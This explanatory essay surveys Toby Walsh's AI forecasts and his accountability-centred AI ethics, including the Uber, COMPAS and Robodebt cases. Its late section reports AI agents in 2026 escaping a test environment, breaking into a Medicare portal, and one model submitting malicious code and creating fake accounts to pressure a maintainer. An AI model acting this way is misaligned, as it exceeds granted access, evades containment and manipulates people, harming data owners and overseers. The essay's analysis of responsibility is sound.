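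Walsh considered one of his strongest arguments to be that doing a task is different from getting better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but every advance in deep learning itself had come from people, not from the speech recognisers. People also find it easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn. Yampolskiy answered that a machine better than humans at everything would by definition be better at AI research. But he called Walsh's argument probably the strongest of the six objections, because nobody knew whether such improvement was possible.

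The disagreement about diminishing returns comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and its first improvement adds a half. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which never exceeds 2, however many times the machine improves itself. Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains need not have a ceiling. The harmonic series

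1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

eventually passes any number. But it does so extremely slowly, and a machine improving at that rate would need more than 12,000 improvements to become ten times as intelligent as it was at the start. His example disproves a ceiling without providing an explosion. For that, each gain has to make the next one easier, which Yampolskiy thought possible and Walsh thought unlikely.

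Walsh's last two arguments are that physics limits any machine, and that some problems are impossible for every computer or would take far too long to solve. Yampolskiy accepted this but replied that the limits may be very far away, and that a machine needn't solve impossible problems to be much cleverer than people. Walsh had conceded that human intelligence may be nowhere near the limit, so these arguments rule out endless growth but are little help in predicting the next few decades.

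All of this is consistent with expecting human-level AI. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) separates the idea of a singularity into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Walsh accepted superintelligence but doubted acceleration. He thought people might have to program the improvements "painfully ourselves", in which case machines would overtake people, but not suddenly.

His point about self-improvement has held up least well. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period to October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This falls short of an explosion, and forecasters still disagree about whether one will follow. The AI Futures Project now expects one to start in 2027, according to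 jefftk (2026) in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that self-improvement probably won't set one off, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

### The date in late 2026

In 2017 Walsh listed manipulation, common-sense reasoning and understanding language as fundamental difficulties for AI and robotics. Chatbots have largely overcome the difficulty with language, and much of the one with common-sense reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as *Live Science* reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress surprised even people close to the field.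 The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would take another decade to work properly, and two months later wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither defined the term. One test of such claims, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between steps.

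Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a stricter standard: a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He would test whether it could rediscover Einstein's physics from what people knew beforehand. In October 2026 he expected such a system within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). His estimate had long been five to ten years, and was three to five at the beginning of 2026, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

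Both men work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to discount their dates, but Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives a reason not to discount them too far. Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had underestimated progress and the public had underestimated it even more. He himself had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. These forecasts were about the near future, so doing well at them is only modest evidence of being right about human-level AI.

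For mental work, 2062 looks decades too late. But Walsh's definition covers most professions, including nurses, cooks and plumbers, whose jobs need a body. Physical manipulation is the one difficulty on his 2017 list that remains largely unsolved, and it could delay the machine he described well beyond the dates Hassabis and Legg expect. The experts gave a 10% chance of success by the mid-2030s, so an early arrival would not strictly prove their forecasts wrong. It would make Walsh's advice to dampen public expectations look awkward, however, because the readers of *The Conversation*, whose median forecast was 2039, would have come closer than the specialists.

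### What Walsh says now

In August 2026 Walsh told the Walsroder Zeitung (*KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, 2026) that AI helps him with proofs, and that scientists who don't use it won't be able to compete. He has been vaguer about when AI will reach human level. His address to the National Press Club in Canberra on 25 February 2026 was titled "AI: doom or boom?", which he said should have been "boom AND doom". UNSW's summary of the speech, *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), contains no forecast of human-level AI. He spoke about the harm technology companies were already doing, and complained that over five years Canada had invested six times as much in AI as Australia, and Singapore fifteen times as much.

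*God AI*, which came out in September, is about machines cleverer than people and whether they could wipe out humanity. Walsh gives several reasons why people might be unable to build them. For instance, bees are intelligent in their way, but nobody imagines they could build something smarter than a bee. He also thinks AI's promoters overrate intelligence and neglect power, and he compares superintelligent machines with corporations, which already do things no individual can. Bill Browne, who reviewed the book for The Point (2026), still got the impression that Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI "probably within this lifetime".

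That phrase is Browne's, and it fits almost any date under discussion, including 2062, when a child born in 2026 will be 36. It also fits Walsh's 2016 prediction of 30 or 40 years, so it is poor evidence that he has changed his mind. He doesn't seem to have publicly replaced 2062 with another year.

His publisher has again been bolder, calling the singularity a "very real possibility" in the NetGalley description of the American edition (2026), but the description defines it as the point at which AI develops faster than people can control it. A machine could get out of control without the exponential growth that Walsh argued against in 2016. *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an extract published by Walsh and Osborne (2026), covers one way this might happen, in which an advanced AI carries out a badly thought-out instruction with disastrous results.

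## AI ethics: the argument from real failures

Walsh's argument in *Machines Behaving Badly* starts from systems already in use, so it doesn't depend on when, or whether, machines will match people. He asks who should be held responsible when these systems hurt someone. He thinks a machine can't be, so the people and companies behind it must be.

### Why a machine cannot answer for what it does

In June 2022, soon after the book came out, Walsh gave a public lecture on the same theme in Vienna. *Why We Rely on Badly Behaving Machines* (Aichinger-Fankhauser, 2022) reported that he used a smartphone, which feels no pain, to illustrate his point that nobody can punish a machine. In Griffith University's transcript of the 2023 conversation with O'Brien, Walsh adds that law and morality both need "a conscious sentient being" to hold to account. He would therefore allow machines autonomy only in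 limited circumstances, where it is clear who will answer for them.

If a machine can't be responsible for a death, it doesn't follow that somebody else is. Everyone involved may have taken reasonable care, and the death may have been impossible to foresee. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this as a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Walsh's conclusion works less well as a deduction than as a demand that someone agree to answer for the machine before it is switched on.

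His premise about consciousness is also stronger than he needs. Courts fine companies, which have no feelings, because a fine hurts shareholders and worries managers, who may then change what the company does. Fining a robot would only hurt its owner, so Walsh's practical conclusion still holds.

Walsh told the Vienna audience that AI benefits some people and harms others. The data behind a system reflect the prejudices of the time and place they came from, and he cited resulting failures in credit scoring, school grading and hiring. He also blamed crude targets. Facebook wanted to predict meaningful engagement but measured it by likes and clicks, which in his account led to fake news and polarisation. A new algorithm with the same targets would have much the same results.

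### A death in Arizona

Walsh spoke about the book at the Auckland Writers Festival in May 2023, the same month as his last *Late Night Live* interview. RNZ's *The Morality of AI, with Toby Walsh* (2023) introduces a recording of the session with the question of what happens if an autonomous AI harms or kills someone, and adds that this "already has" happened, without naming a case. The best documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit her.

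The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records and published its findings in November 2019. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded the history of her movements whenever the classification changed, so it failed to detect that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but the engineers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms. They had also disabled Volvo's own emergency brakes while the computer was driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

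The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and got three years' probation.

So a person was held responsible for the machine, but she had the least say in how it worked. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Walsh's rule needs to identify the right person, not just put a name on file.

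### Risk scores and two kinds of fairness

Stilgherrian lists algorithmic policing among the subjects of his September 2022 podcast with Walsh, *The 9pm Killer Robot Restaurant Booking with UNSW Scientia Professor Toby Walsh*. His notes link to *Machine Bias* (2016), the best-known investigation of crime-prediction software, by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the American news organisation ProPublica.

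The software, COMPAS, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same thing for both groups, since roughly equal shares of high-scoring black and white defendants reoffended.

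Both sides had calculated correctly. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A will reoffend but only 20 in group B. In each group, a tool labels 80% of the reoffenders "high risk", and 80% of its "high risk" labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Correct labels | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
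| Harmless people labelled high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tool is fair by Northpointe's standard, because the label is equally reliable for both groups, but unfair by ProPublica's, because a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the label as one in group B. The court could equalise these rates at 20% by labelling 16 harmless people in group B instead of 4. But then only 16 of the 32 labels in group B would be correct, so "high risk" would mean an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

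The general relation is

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and c the share of reoffenders the tool catches. If v and c are the same for both groups and p is not, the false alarm rates must differ, unless every label is correct. A designer could still equalise v and the false alarm rate, but only by letting c differ, so that the tool missed far more reoffenders in group A. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related one the same year.

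Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but unless prediction is perfect, somebody has to choose which unfairness to accept. That is a good argument for Walsh's view that the responsibility is human. The data are also a problem, because "reoffended" means "faced a new charge", and police don't watch every neighbourhood equally closely.

Nobody was obviously held to account for COMPAS's errors. In July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep using the scores, provided they received written warnings about the limitations and did not let a score determine the sentence. Judges therefore remain responsible for weighing a number whose formula the company keeps secret.

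### Faces and debts

In his talk with O'Brien, Walsh discussed facial recognition mainly as a tool of the Chinese state, an example in which the harm comes from a system that works. He said it could scan a billion faces in a minute, and that George Orwell was wrong about one thing, because computers would do the watching instead of people.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched a blurred security image to his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. The mistake came to light when he held the security image up beside his face. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone.

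Robodebt, which Walsh also discussed with Stilgherrian, did harm on a much larger scale. From July 2016 the Australian government compared the income welfare recipients had declared with their annual income in tax records, averaged over 26 fortnights. A person might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, lose their job, and honestly declare no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging would show $1,000 every fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden $13,000. The government then asked recipients to repay benefits and left them to find old payslips to prove they had declared their income correctly.

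Recipients and welfare lawyers spotted the error within months, and from early 2017 a tribunal member ruled repeatedly that averaging did not prove a debt. The government carried on until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, Deanna Amato's, was unlawful. By then it had claimed about $1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The 2021 class action settlement, usually reported as $1.8 billion, consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts. Only $112 million was compensation, though the government agreed in 2025 to pay a further $475 million.

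The royal commission into robodebt was still under way when Walsh spoke on *Late Night Live* in May 2023. That July the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. A public service inquiry later found that twelve current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

Robodebt used no machine learning, and a clerk with a calculator would have got the same wrong answers more slowly. It is therefore weak evidence of anything peculiar to AI, but it is the clearest support for Walsh's thesis, because the computer did exactly what officials had told it to do.

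### How much four cases can prove

An investigator who starts from a failure can establish that it happened and often how, down to the second in Herzberg's case. But calculating a failure rate also requires counting the trips, scores and matches that went well, which such an investigation leaves out.

A failure also doesn't show that people would have done better. Walsh makes this point about cars. He told O'Brien that about 1,000 Australians would die on the roads in the following year, nearly all through human error, and that autonomous cars would bring the figure close to zero within 20 or 30 years. Herzberg's death can't confirm or refute that claim. Testing it would require comparing crash rates for computers and people driving on similar roads.

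Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS risk scores with human judgement in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They gave people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from Broward County and asked them to predict who would reoffend. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and the participants' pooled guesses 67%. The participants also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones, even when they hadn't been told anyone's race. These results weaken the case for the software, which courts had bought for its expertise, but they give no reason to think that unaided judgement would be fairer.

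### Present harms and loss of control

Many AI researchers think Walsh's cases are the wrong ones to focus on. They worry that much more capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended and that people will be unable to stop them. A method based on past failures is badly suited to this danger because people might not recover from the first such failure. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported similar testimony from former AI company insiders at a New York City Council hearing in October. The insiders feared that current safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later".

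O'Brien never asked Walsh about this directly. Walsh came closest to answering it when he explained why intelligence itself didn't trouble him: "the smarter you are, hopefully, the more thoughtful" you will be. That argument rests mostly on hope, because plenty of clever people have been cruel, and skill at reaching a goal doesn't guarantee that the goal is decent.

A better reply for Walsh would be that if companies gave machines autonomy only where someone could clearly be held responsible for them, they would also tightly restrict the most dangerous systems. The two worries need not compete for attention either. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about catastrophe did not make them less concerned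 about bias or misinformation. They didn't test whether reading about immediate harms makes people less concerned about catastrophe, which is the objection to Walsh.

Walsh reasons about weapons the way his critics reason about losing control of AI. He complained to O'Brien that the world had regulated chemical weapons and landmines only after seeing what they did to people, and he feared it would again wait for victims.

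### The agents of 2026

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out the steps of a task itself. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems got out of a closed test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that the agents had concluded the solution to their test would be there.

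In the case that mattered most in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June while doing an ordinary task, researching medical spending. The agent was running inside the company without the safeguards of its public models, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from a government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, using documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back through billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible at an address for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent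 reached patients' records.

Walsh's thesis rules out the excuse that the AI was to blame. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026), a collection of scientists' comments on the July attack, one scientist warns that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for institutions to shift responsibility. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly calls talk of rogue machines a distraction from the real problem. OpenAI built the agent, ran it and chose to leave the safeguards off. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) shows that the company accepted at least some of the blame.

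The company's legal responsibility is harder to determine. Under Australia's criminal code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this break-in, and the agent isn't a legal person. A negligence claim is more promising because it depends on what the company should have foreseen, and each published case makes the next one easier to foresee.

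In another July incident, two institutions share the responsibility. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing an Anthropic model when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said no harm resulted. Anthropic had trained the model, and the institute's test ran with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. It is true here that "humans are responsible", but that doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the two institutions.

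With robodebt, officials wrote a bad rule and the computer applied it, whereas nobody had written the rule in the 2026 Medicare case. The Medicare case formally met Walsh's requirement of a clear line to an accountable person, since one company controlled everything, but that company took almost eight weeks to record what its agent had done. Nobody can answer for an act they haven't noticed, so his principle also needs monitoring and a duty to report.

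### What Walsh asks of parliament

Some of that may now become law. On 10 November the Australian government announced a regulator for AI and compulsory reporting of AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach helped, but the government had already changed course before OpenAI reported it in September. An August note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), forecast legislation on national AI standards in early 2027.

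Walsh had been asking for dedicated AI laws for some time. At the National Press Club in February, he said that "fresh harms" needed fresh laws and gave the ban on distributing deepfake nudes as an example. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* records his complaint that ministers had ignored almost all his advice. They had also dropped a permanent AI advisory board after spending $188,000 to choose twelve nominees. Walsh wanted independent experts back.

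Walsh was angriest when discussing Adam Raine, an American teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. Walsh said that the company had deliberately removed safeguards to keep users engaged, and that he hoped the parents would win. The allegation is for a court to decide, but if it is right, the fault lies in a commercial decision, which is where *Machines Behaving Badly* would place it.

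He also wants company officers to be personally liable. He told O'Brien that after the 2019 Christchurch massacre Australia had made executives criminally responsible for leaving violent material online, and that platforms now removed it faster. But enforcement can be difficult. He had just heard at a meeting with a minister that Facebook had spent five years resisting an Australian privacy case by arguing that it did not operate in Australia.

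In February Walsh had promised that he and his colleagues would from then on give their advice in public, which he expected politicians to find "much more uncomfortable than I will". In October he wrote a Guardian article about the questioning of OpenAI by the parliamentary committee on AI, which both houses had set up on 20 August. The article led to the clash with Senator Duniam over why Walsh hadn't sent in tougher questions himself. Brookes describes the two men as bickering.

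Duniam had a point, since an expert can suggest questions before the hearing. But questioning witnesses is the committee's job, and there was plenty left to ask. The tabled documents, which gave new details of OpenAI's delay, came out on 23 November because another senator, Fatima Payman, had requested them.
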